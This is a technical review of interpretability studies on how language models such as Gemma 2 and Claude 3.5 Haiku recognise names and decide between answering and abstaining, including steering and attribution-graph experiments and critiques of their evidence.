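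An experiment by Che and Li casts doubt on the role of the known-name feature in recall. They asked the same questions about 500 things, using both a common and a rare name for each, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". With the common name, the known-name feature was more active and accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher. Copying the feature's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at the same position raised it by 10.6 points, which shows that the information that improved recall was present at that token but not contained in this feature.

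### Stated certainty and a feature that predicts errors

A model can decline a question that doesn't ask whether it recognises the name, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested the directions by asking directly whether the model knew a name. Their questions took the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", with other names and types substituted. They measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

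For known names, adding the unknown-name direction lowered this difference. For unknown names, Gemma 2 2B was biased towards "Yes" even without an edit, and adding the known-name direction slightly increased this bias. The directions thus affected the model's answers about whether it knew a name, as well as whether it abstained. The unedited model's bias shows that these answers can be wrong even when its internal activity separates known from unknown names.

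The researchers then looked for a different signal, one that might predict errors on questions the model does answer. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, because a suitable SAE was available for it. They dropped the questions on which the model abstained and recorded its activity at a template token between the question and the answer. For each feature, they compared the average activity before correct and wrong answers, adjusting for variation within each group. They again preferred features that worked across types of name, but left out basketball players because the model abstained on almost all of those questions.

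The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732, which means that for a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, it is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements about undisclosed or unsettled matters, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It seems to represent "this is unknown" in general, including things unknown to the people in a news story.

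Because the researchers considered only questions the model answered, this feature was often active when the model went on to give a false answer anyway. That pattern fits both a control failure and rewarded guessing. The test measured only prediction, so it does not show that the feature influences whether the model answers. With a score of 0.732, this feature alone would also miss many errors.

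### Reuse of base-model directions by chat models

The steering experiments used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2, and the researchers chose the features by studying that model. Yet the directions also changed whether the chat version declined to answer. Developers encourage models to decline during chat training. Google's report on Gemma 2, for example, describes using training examples that reward declining in order to reduce hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training used an existing recognition mechanism instead of building a new one.

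The transfer is good evidence that the chat model's later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence that chat training taught the model to decline to answer based on this direction specifically, because the edits were so strong.

Two other comparisons of base and chat models suggest that chat training partly reuses and partly changes what the base model learned. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used the weights that turn Gemma 2 2B's residual stream into logits to build two directions, one from words that open cautious answers and one from words that open refusals. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.12 both before and after chat training. Since both directions came from the output weights, this mainly shows that chat training left those weights almost unchanged.

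The positions of the names along the "cautious" direction differed between the base and chat models. Real names lay further towards caution than invented ones in the base model, but chat training reversed this order by a wide margin. It seems to have kept the direction and changed which names activate it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) also found signs of new features. A crosscoder is a version of an SAE that describes the activity of two models with one shared dictionary, which lets researchers look for features that only one of them has. One feature specific to the chat model, which the study labels "knowledge boundaries", is active when the model lacks access to information. Another responds to prompts with missing information. Chat models may therefore combine name recognition from pretraining with signals that chat training adds.

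### Familiarity and self-knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues write in the paper that their features suggest models "might have self-knowledge", which they define as internal representations of a model's own capabilities. In the abstract in the conference record, they write more firmly that the work "shows that models can have self-knowledge". They don't claim in either version that a model is aware of anything. They add in the paper that this self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply any other kind.

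The labels support a modest version of the claim because they depend on what the model itself can answer. However, a model can usually answer more questions about names that appear often in its training data, so a signal for familiar names would get a high separation score even if it carried no information about specific facts. Such a signal would poorly predict whether the model can answer a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life.

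Grzegorz Brzezinka's study of Polish language models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), tried to separate a model's familiarity with a name from how plausible the name looks. Its signal, which measures how unevenly activity is spread over a model's neurons, distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. If the signal reflected only familiarity, it should distinguish obscure real athletes from invented ones no better than chance, because the model has little information about either, but the AUROC was 0.70–0.82. The signal may therefore partly reflect how plausible a name looks, though it may also reflect faint familiarity with the obscure athletes. It was much less informative about whether an answer would be correct.

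### Edits within the normal range

The original edits were about twice as long as the residual stream. Che and Li found that these edits pushed the unknown-name feature to about 118, far outside its usual range. On 400 questions about unknown names, the feature's median value was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7.

They then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name. At 15.5, a value that about one name in twenty exceeds, abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. At 117.8, it rose to 49.0%. The published version of the edit, which also changes the tokens after the name, had raised abstention by 46 percentage points. Much of its effect may therefore come from changing tokens close to where the answer begins, rather than from making the name seem less familiar.

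In a second test, Che and Li swapped the feature's ordinary values between matched questions. Across 148 pairs, Gemma 2 2B abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown name than on the known one. The researchers copied the feature's value from the unknown name into the question about the known name and measured how much of this gap the copy reproduced. They also copied the value the other way and measured how much of the gap disappeared. They then repeated both swaps in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B with a broader direction, the difference between the model's average activity on known and unknown names.

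| Signal swapped | Share of gap reproduced on known names | Share of gap removed on unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects of the single features was clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects, but in opposite ways. In Llama, giving a known name the typical value of an unknown name raised abstention almost to the usual level for unknown names. Making the reverse change to an unknown name hardly reduced abstention, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information.

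In Gemma, setting the signal for an unknown name to its usual value for a known name removed 61% of the gap in abstention, or about 17 points. The model then attempted more questions about names for which it had got every tested fact wrong. This is better evidence about natural fabrication than the original steering, because the inserted value is one the model produces on its own. It still does not show that the signal has the wrong value when an unedited Gemma fabricates.

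The small effects of the single features are compatible with the large effect of removing the unknown-name direction from the weights, because Che and Li edited one token in one layer, while the change to the weights applied everywhere. They demonstrated the difference with another direction, which controls whether Gemma follows an instruction to refuse. Setting that direction to zero at one token reduced refusals by 5 points, while removing it from all layers and positions reduced them by 45 points.

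### Other models and other directions

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The best one separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not make the model better at choosing when to abstain. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to zero, a much larger effect than removing 200 random features. The edit increased hallucination, but the loss of all correct answers suggests that it may have damaged the model's recall as well as any ability to judge what it knows.

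Detecting an invented name also doesn't guarantee control over the response. Galeone and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Steering with the difference between the model's average activity on each group was meant to increase abstention but reduced it. The researchers also found an SAE feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it even to 50 times its normal activity did not change abstention. That feature came from layer 22, whereas the unknown-name feature of Ferrando and colleagues came from layer 15, so the result concerns a different signal.

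An informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, added features that were active for Michael Jordan to a prompt about "Michael Batkin", the name used in Anthropic's experiment on Claude. The base model's probability for "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the most likely next word. The edit used 4,697 features, many of which presumably carried facts about Jordan. It therefore shows that adding one person's associations can produce a specific false answer about another, but it is weaker evidence about a general signal for known names.

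The strongest case of an added direction making a model fabricate comes from a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked it in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. The familiarity direction was the model's average activity on the well-known athletes minus its average on the other two groups. Adding this direction lowered the abstention rate on obscure and invented names from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies. Subtracting it raised the abstention rate on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%.

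These edits were also much smaller than the ones in Gemma 2. The edit that eliminated abstention was equivalent to about 13% of the residual stream's length, and the edit that made the model always abstain was equivalent to about 39%. However, Brzezinka applied them at every token, including those of the answer. Unlike a single known-name feature, the direction runs from the average unknown name to the average known one, so an edit along it can add familiarity and remove unfamiliarity at the same time. This may be why the edit worked when the known-name feature in Gemma 2 had little effect.

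The controls leave some doubt about what the direction represents. Random directions of the same size never caused abstention, but at the relevant strengths they turned every response into broken text. This shows that random directions do not produce fluent biographies, but it does not test whether another meaningful direction would. Brzezinka also computed the direction from the same athletes used in the steering test. He notes that the experiment does not establish that the model's normal judgement of familiarity influences its decision to abstain.

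Of the four model families in the study, only Gemma 4 abstained. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, although probes on them distinguished real names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93. These models fabricated answers despite having information that could have supported abstention, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they had been trained to use it that way.

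## The default refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, seems to decline to answer questions by default. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found groups of features that appear to produce this default and others that suppress it for familiar names. By editing these groups, they made the model invent a sport for one person and a publication for another. They also proposed that the same features cause some natural hallucinations, because a familiar name can suppress the default even when the model doesn't know the answer, but their evidence for this comes mainly from a single question.

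### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, showing how much each contributed to the others and to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic researchers make one. They consider a model's own neurons too hard to label, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder.

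Like an SAE, a transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it approximates a computation rather than describing the model's activity at one point. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

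The model with this substitute in place is called the replacement model. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back as fixed terms and hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The replacement then produces exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

contribution = activity of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

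A feature is active if the sum of the contributions to it exceeds its threshold. The researchers then remove the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Finally, they manually group features that seem to play the same role.

A replacement model can match the original's output while computing it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with one-step shortcuts, and the training penalty that keeps most features inactive encouraged it to do so. The paper also offers preliminary evidence of similar mismatches in real language models.

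Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. When attention is held fixed, changing one group of features is almost guaranteed to change the groups it connects to directly. The effect on the model's output is better evidence because the method does not guarantee it.

### Abstention as the default

Haiku can fabricate an answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, without any edit. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. They attribute the difference to training that discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant.

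The attribution graph for "I", the first word of the apology, shows two competing paths. In one, features related to sport raise the logits for names of sports. The other is stronger and runs through a group of features labelled "can't answer". In other text, these features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or replies that it lacks information.

The "can't answer" group had two main sources of input. The first was a set of features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, which is why the researchers describe abstention as the default. The second was a group labelled "unknown name". The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names both activated this group, so the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

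For a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated another group of features, labelled "known answer", which are active when someone asks the assistant about people or things it is likely to know about. Both the Jordan features and the "known answer" group suppressed "can't answer", so little inhibited the path to "Basketball".

Suppose a conversation contributes 3 to a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name contributes 2, and full recognition of a name contributes −6. For Batkin, the total is 3 + 2 = 5, so the feature is active and the model abstains. For Jordan, it is 3 − 6 = −3, so the feature is inactive and the model answers. If researchers add the recognition signal for Batkin, the total becomes 5 − 6 = −1, and the model answers there too.

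Suppressed features are hard to find because an attribution graph normally includes only active ones. The "can't answer" features would therefore be missing from a graph of the answer about Jordan, so the researchers identified them by comparing the two prompts and looking at features that were active on at least one.

The label "unknown name" is less certain than the others. These features are consistently active on last names, and the researchers chose the label because of the features' connections in the circuit. The label therefore depends partly on the hypothesis the experiments were meant to test.

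### Batkin and Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by turning each group up or down in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the probability of the first word of the response after each edit. Edit strengths are multiples of a group's normal activity. A negative strength pushes the group below zero, which is a larger change than switching it off.

| Question about | Edit | Most likely first words |
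|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (start of an apology) 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | "Chess" 88% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", 91% together |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
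| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

With each of the three edits, the model made up an answer, usually chess, when asked about Batkin's sport. In the unedited model, "Chess" was already the only sport among the five most likely first words, at 0.01%. The edits therefore seem to have removed the competing apology, leaving a guess that the model already favoured over other sports. Lindsey and colleagues call the choice seemingly random. It was arbitrary in that nothing the model had learned connected Batkin with chess, but the model was not equally likely to pick any sport.

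For the question about Jordan, inhibiting "known answer" produced words that suggest doubt, although the model plainly has the information. Activating "can't answer" made an apology the most likely response, but "Basketball" still had a probability of 34%.

Activating "unknown name" had almost no effect on the answer, and stronger edits broke the model before they made it abstain. At +20×, the "can't answer" group remained at 8% of its level for Batkin, possibly because the "known answer" group was still fully active and kept suppressing it. In Gemma 2, by contrast, adding the direction for unknown names could make the model decline a question about a famous player. The two models may use their signals for unfamiliar names differently, or the similarly labeled features may not correspond closely.

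### An invented paper by Josh Batson

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the study. The model abstained. The "can't answer" features were active, as were two features that appeared to represent unknown names, but none of the "known answer" features were active.

Activating the "known answer" group changed the response gradually. At +5×, the model no longer apologised. It described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers and was known for work in computer science, but it still declined to give a title. At +15×, it called him an American author and credited him with a work called "The Batson Principle", about ethical decisions in business.

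The response at +15× is a fabrication, since the edit gave the model no information about Batson's work. The response at +5× is harder to explain with the proposed circuit. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups had already fallen to between 0 and 10% of their reference levels, yet the model did not invent a title. Something outside these groups, or a later change in their activity as the model wrote, must have helped prevent it from doing so. The graph covers only the first word of a response, and in this example the model still declined to give the requested fact after it stopped opening with an apology.

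### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

The fourth question produced a hallucination without any edit. Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper, often called AlexNet, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. Lindsey and colleagues consider it a reasonable guess, because both Karpathy and the paper are closely associated with deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. They wanted to know why the model guessed here but abstained when asked about Batson.

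Their hypothesis depends on the difference between recognising a name and knowing a fact about the person. A model can recognise a name that appeared often in its training data, but to name one of that person's papers, it must also have learned to associate the person with a specific title. Recognition and knowledge tend to occur together, so a model that answers whenever it recognises a name will usually be right about famous people, though it will be wrong more often about their less famous details.

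In the arithmetic example, suppose that the name Karpathy contributes −4 to the "can't answer" feature. The total is then 3 − 4 = −1, so the model answers whether or not it can recall a title.

This hypothesis of failed self-assessment predicts that the "known answer" features will be active before the error and that inhibiting them will make the model abstain. Lindsey and colleagues found some support for both predictions. Several of the features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers inhibited these features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and at −10× the model declined to name a paper.

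At −10×, however, the model replied that Karpathy had written numerous influential papers and asked which field the user was interested in. The edit restored abstention in that the model gave no title, but the model did not treat Karpathy as an unfamiliar name or say that it lacked the information.

The strength of the edit also limits the conclusions it supports. None of the "known answer" features were active when the model abstained about Josh Batson, so if their activity for Karpathy was the problem, setting it to zero should have been enough to correct it. The experiment pushed the features to −5 and −10 times their normal activity. Inhibiting the same group also made the model express doubt about Jordan's sport, which it knows. A change from answering to declining therefore does not establish that the original activity was mistaken.

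The "known answer" group was at 28% of its Jordan level on the Batkin question, which the model declined to answer, but at no more than 16% on the Karpathy question, which it answered. This comparison is rough, because the group may not contain exactly the same features on each prompt, but it suggests that the group's activity does not by itself determine whether the model answers. Other features specific to Karpathy may suppress "can't answer" directly, as the Jordan features did for Jordan. That would still fit the idea that recognising a name causes the error, but the "known answer" group would be less important.

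It is also possible that Haiku knew the fact it needed. In a longer response printed with the experiment, the model attributes AlexNet to Karpathy, then withdraws the claim and offers "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a 2015 paper that Karpathy co-authored. If so, a signal that the model could name one of his papers would have been correct, and the error would have come from retrieving the wrong title first. Abstaining would have withheld an answer the model could give.

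The Karpathy error is therefore a hallucination but not a clear case of fabrication. Like the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, it is a plausible but false answer about a familiar person, produced by a strong association. The model's failure to recognize a name is more obviously relevant to the questions about Batkin and Batson, which the model handled correctly until the researchers edited it.

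A stronger test would keep the name fixed and vary the question, for example by asking for Karpathy's profession and then for the title of one of his obscure papers. The "known answer" features should be equally active for both questions if they track only recognition, but less active for the second if they track whether the model can answer. Researchers would also need to compare many correct and false answers about equally familiar people. Lindsey and colleagues group "known answer" and "known entity" features together, so their edits do not separate the two possibilities.

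*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) suggests that the mechanism could give the model a simple form of knowledge about what it knows, but might only make a plausible guess from how familiar a name is. It describes the Karpathy case as "some evidence" that a wrong guess of this kind causes a real hallucination. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is less cautious, and says the research shows that such wrong guesses can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Karpathy is a poor example of that, since the model knew his field and apparently one of his papers.

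The account is also compatible with the idea that training rewards guessing. If the model can recall the answers to most questions about familiar people, training that rewards correct answers could teach it to answer when it recognizes the person. The resulting circuit would work as trained and still make mistakes about people like Karpathy. An attribution graph describes the circuit after training and does not show which rewards produced it.

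### Limits of the method

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and describe them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. The four names therefore can't be used to estimate how often Haiku's hallucinations involve this circuit.

The researchers also acknowledge that they had to make the edits very strong compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, which suggests to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues, who often need strong edits too, give a similar explanation. If other features have the same effect as the edited ones, researchers must change the edited ones much more to overcome the rest. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the edited model may be in a state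 that never occurs naturally.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a replacement model predicts the effects of edits to a smaller research model with 18 layers. One layer after an edit, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over later layers. Predictions about a feature's immediate effects are therefore more reliable than predictions about a long chain of effects that ends in the output.

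The graphs hold attention fixed, so they also omit any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Ferrando and colleagues found such an effect for known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama. If Haiku has a similar mechanism, an attribution graph would show what the attention heads copied from the name but not why they attended to it.

### Later work on Claude

Anthropic does not appear to have published a repeat of these experiments in a newer Claude model. Its closest follow-up, in *Circuits Updates* (2025), also used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers told the model to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, and it replied that it didn't know. Without the instruction, it correctly answered that the root is irrational and equals 3√3.

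An attribution graph indicated that "I don't know" features became more active when the model played a child. A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive when the researchers asked for the square root of 25, which the model answered even when playing a preschooler. Activating the feature made the model more likely to decline. But the feature was also active when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly, so it is not enough on its own to make the model decline.

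This preliminary study of one graph does not establish that the "I don't know" features are the same as the "can't answer" group. It does show that Haiku can activate abstention signals when it has the answer. Such signals seem to depend partly on what the character the model is playing would know, so their strength does not purely measure the model's own knowledge.

A result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) may help explain why activating "unknown name" failed to make the model abstain about Jordan. Two features both respond to the word "green" and raise the logits of words related to green. Both were active when researchers asked for the colour of grass, but inhibiting only one of them changed the answer. The other affected the numerical codes that computers use for colours. Features that look alike can have different effects because they connect to different later features.

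The researchers tested this on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature, the correct one had an average normalised rank of 0.457, where 0 means that it always came first. Adding information about later connections improved the average to 0.381, and providing all the available information improved it only to 0.355, so identifying the right feature from its description remained difficult. A feature labelled "unknown name" therefore may not control whether the model abstains on every question about a name.

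### Tests in open models

The informal experiment that gave Batkin thousands of Jordan's features also included a search for a similar circuit in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The base model does not abstain by default, so it had no equivalent of "can't answer" to suppress. Moderately boosting the added features made "basketball" more likely for Batkin, but boosting them to five times their normal activity lowered the word's probability to 1.6%, below its unedited level.

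The experiment found no small group of features that controlled recognition. Removing all the features specific to the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. A smaller set of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not for invented names. Removing these had less effect than removing 535 random features. Recognition may be spread across many features in Gemma, though a different kind of transcoder or a different way of choosing features might reveal a more compact mechanism.

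Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked chat models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after training. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on the other 147. It abstained only on questions about events after training, even though it got about two thirds of the obscure facts wrong.

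Qwen apparently answers by default and abstains only when given a cue, such as a recent date. This is the reverse of the circuit proposed for Haiku, in which refusal is the default. Kazei looked for a distinct feature that accompanied Qwen's false answers and found none. He concludes that a false answer comes from the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the required fact is missing. A model that answers by default can fabricate without misclassifying an unfamiliar name as familiar, because nothing would have made it abstain.

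Kazei also tested how much changing the first word affects the rest of the response. Adding a suitable vector to the internal state just before the first word made Qwen and Gemma 2 2B begin to abstain on every question they had previously answered falsely. Only about a third of Qwen's responses went on to abstain, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing Qwen to begin with the same words, without editing its internal state, worked equally often. In Gemma, 87% of the responses became real abstentions when the added vector was longer than the original state, but only 30–40% did with smaller edits.

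Pushing in the opposite direction turned most of Qwen's abstentions into false answers and left its correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model begins to abstain, without changing the facts it can recall. The edits in Haiku are similarly ambiguous, because Lindsey and colleagues measured the effects on Batkin and Jordan mainly through the first word. The first word shows whether the model fabricates when the answer is a single word, but a longer response, such as the one about Batson at +5×, can open differently and still withhold the fact.

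## Components that decide between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to find control failure inside a model, though they too rely on the first word of the response. They measured how strongly ten open models leaned towards answering before writing anything, and traced this leaning to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers. They conclude that the models detect when a question has no available answer, but that the components favouring abstention act too late and too weakly to prevent a false answer. Their results support the claim about detection better than the claim about abstention. The models wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered, and the clearest evidence of weak abstention comes from edits that may simply have broken the models.

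### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues divide a model's vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set contains 17 tokens that often open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown", "Cannot" and "I". Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin, which is positive when the model leans towards answering, compares the best candidate from each set:

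margin = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit

The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, so at a margin of 3.25 the top answering token is about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the top abstaining token.

Apart from a constant, the margin is the sum of the components' contributions. Each contribution is the component's output multiplied by the difference between the stored vectors of the two tokens. Suppose these vectors are (2, 1) for the answering token and (1, 2) for the abstaining one. The difference is (1, −1), and three components might contribute as follows:

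| Component | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLP | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Middle attention head | (2, 1) | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| Late MLP | (0, 2.5) | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

The margin is +0.5, so the model answers. The late MLP lowers the margin, but its contribution would have to fall below −3 to make the model abstain. In a real model, dividing the margin among components is approximate, because the final rescaling of the residual stream depends on all the components together.

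Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their claim with an unanswerable question given to Qwen 3.5 4B. Earlier components raised the margin and late ones lowered it, but the margin still ended at +3.25 and the model answered.

### Errors in both directions

The ten models came from five families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4) and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each received 1,000 questions, half of them answerable, from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about topics such as unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. MuSiQue requires a model to combine information from several documents, and its unanswerable questions are missing one of those documents.

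The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, and at least 0.640 for every model and benchmark. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment and interpret it as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

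The models made the opposite error just as often, leaning towards abstaining on an average of 29% of the answerable questions. On MuSiQue, they did so on 42% of answerable questions but leaned towards answering only 10% of unanswerable ones. These figures suggest that the models have an imperfect signal and a threshold that is too low for some kinds of question and too high for others. If abstention were generally too weak, false answers should outnumber false abstentions on all three benchmarks.

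### Finding the components with learned gates

To find the responsible components, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method for attention heads from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component's output, so 1 leaves the component unchanged and 0 removes it. Training adjusts all the gates together without changing the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues added gates for MLP layers and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

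A gate may stay open only because nothing pushes it to close. The researchers therefore continued training twice from the same starting point, once with constant pressure on every gate to open and once with constant pressure on every gate to close. The gate of an irrelevant component opens or closes according to the pressure. They call a component commitment-promoting, or an answering component, if its gate stays open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting, or an abstaining component, if its gate stays closed despite pressure to open.

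They tested 72 to 87 candidates in each model and kept those that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs. The resulting commit-abstain circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's attention heads and MLP layers. Doubling the number of candidates in three models added at most one component, so testing too few candidates does not seem to explain the circuit's small size. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same decision as the full margin on 88% of questions.

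A component labelled "answering" or "abstaining" does not necessarily favour that response. Training opens a component's gate when its contribution is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and closes the gate when it is lower, whatever the sign of the contribution. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method classes it as an abstaining component, although it always favours answering. By the same rule, a component that contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as an answering component, although it favours abstention on the unanswerable questions, where abstention is needed.

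### Amplifying the components

Nguyen and colleagues next multiplied the outputs of each group by a range of factors. The table shows average results at a factor of 3 on the half of the questions reserved for testing. It shows false answers as a share of unanswerable questions and false abstentions as a share of answerable ones.

| Components amplified | False answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
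| None | 0.296 | 0.320 |
| Answering | 0.418 | 0.210 |
| Abstaining | 0.197 | 0.415 |

On average, both groups changed the models' decisions in the direction their names suggest. Amplifying the abstaining components removed 99 false answers per 1,000 unanswerable questions, but it also added 95 false abstentions per 1,000 answerable ones. This trade-off looks more like a higher threshold for answering than better use of a reliable signal of whether a question is answerable. The researchers report no comparison with amplifying randomly chosen components.

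Multiplying the components by much larger factors had different effects. Multiplying the answering components by 1,000 almost eliminated false abstentions. A factor of 3 on the abstaining components had reduced false answers, but a factor of 1,000 left them close to their original rate in eight models. The rate fell from 43% to 31% in one Gemma model and from 28% to 11% in the other.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so shrinks everything else in it when one addition is very large. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a component adds (0, 1). Rescaled to a length of 1, the sum is about (0.995, 0.100), which is still mostly what the model had already computed. If the component's output is multiplied by 1,000, the sum becomes (10, 1000), or about (0.010, 1.000) after rescaling. Further amplification changes little, which is why factors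 of 100 and 1,000 gave nearly the same rates of false answers.

Nguyen and colleagues infer that an answering component's direction is enough to make a model answer, but that an abstaining component's direction is not enough on its own to make it abstain. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, found that it was easier to force Gemma 2 to abstain than to fabricate an answer.

A simpler explanation is that such large edits break the model. A response counts as an answer unless it begins with one of 17 tokens, so nonsense will nearly always count as an answer. This would eliminate false abstentions whichever components the researchers amplified. It would also explain the false answers. The researchers amplified the abstaining components only on questions that the model already answered falsely, so a return to the original rate means that nearly all of these responses again began with a token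 outside those 17.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, guard against this problem by interpreting an edit only if the model still gives a valid response ("True" or "False" in their test). Nguyen and colleagues report no such check.

### Why removing answering components produced more answers

Removing the answering components made the models switch from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions, and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. If these components simply promoted answers, removing them should have made the models abstain more. Removing the abstaining components also favoured answers, with the models switching to an answer on 17.1% of questions and to an abstention on 7.8%.

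Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answering components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components and 0.03 for abstaining ones. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40, worse than chance. This explains why the models became worse at telling the questions apart, but not why most of the decisions that changed went from abstaining to answering.

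This may be because the labelling rule let the answering group include components that lower the margin on unanswerable questions. Removing a component that contributes −2, for example, raises the margin by 2. In the amplification test, doubling the answering components made the average margin more negative in five of the ten models on answerable questions where the models had wrongly abstained, which supports this explanation.

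Removing a component may also change how the rest of the model behaves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which one layer compensates for the removal of another, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is usually incomplete. Nam and colleagues found that a head's role can depend on which other heads are active. The effect of removing a whole group therefore reflects both what the group did and how the remaining components adjusted.

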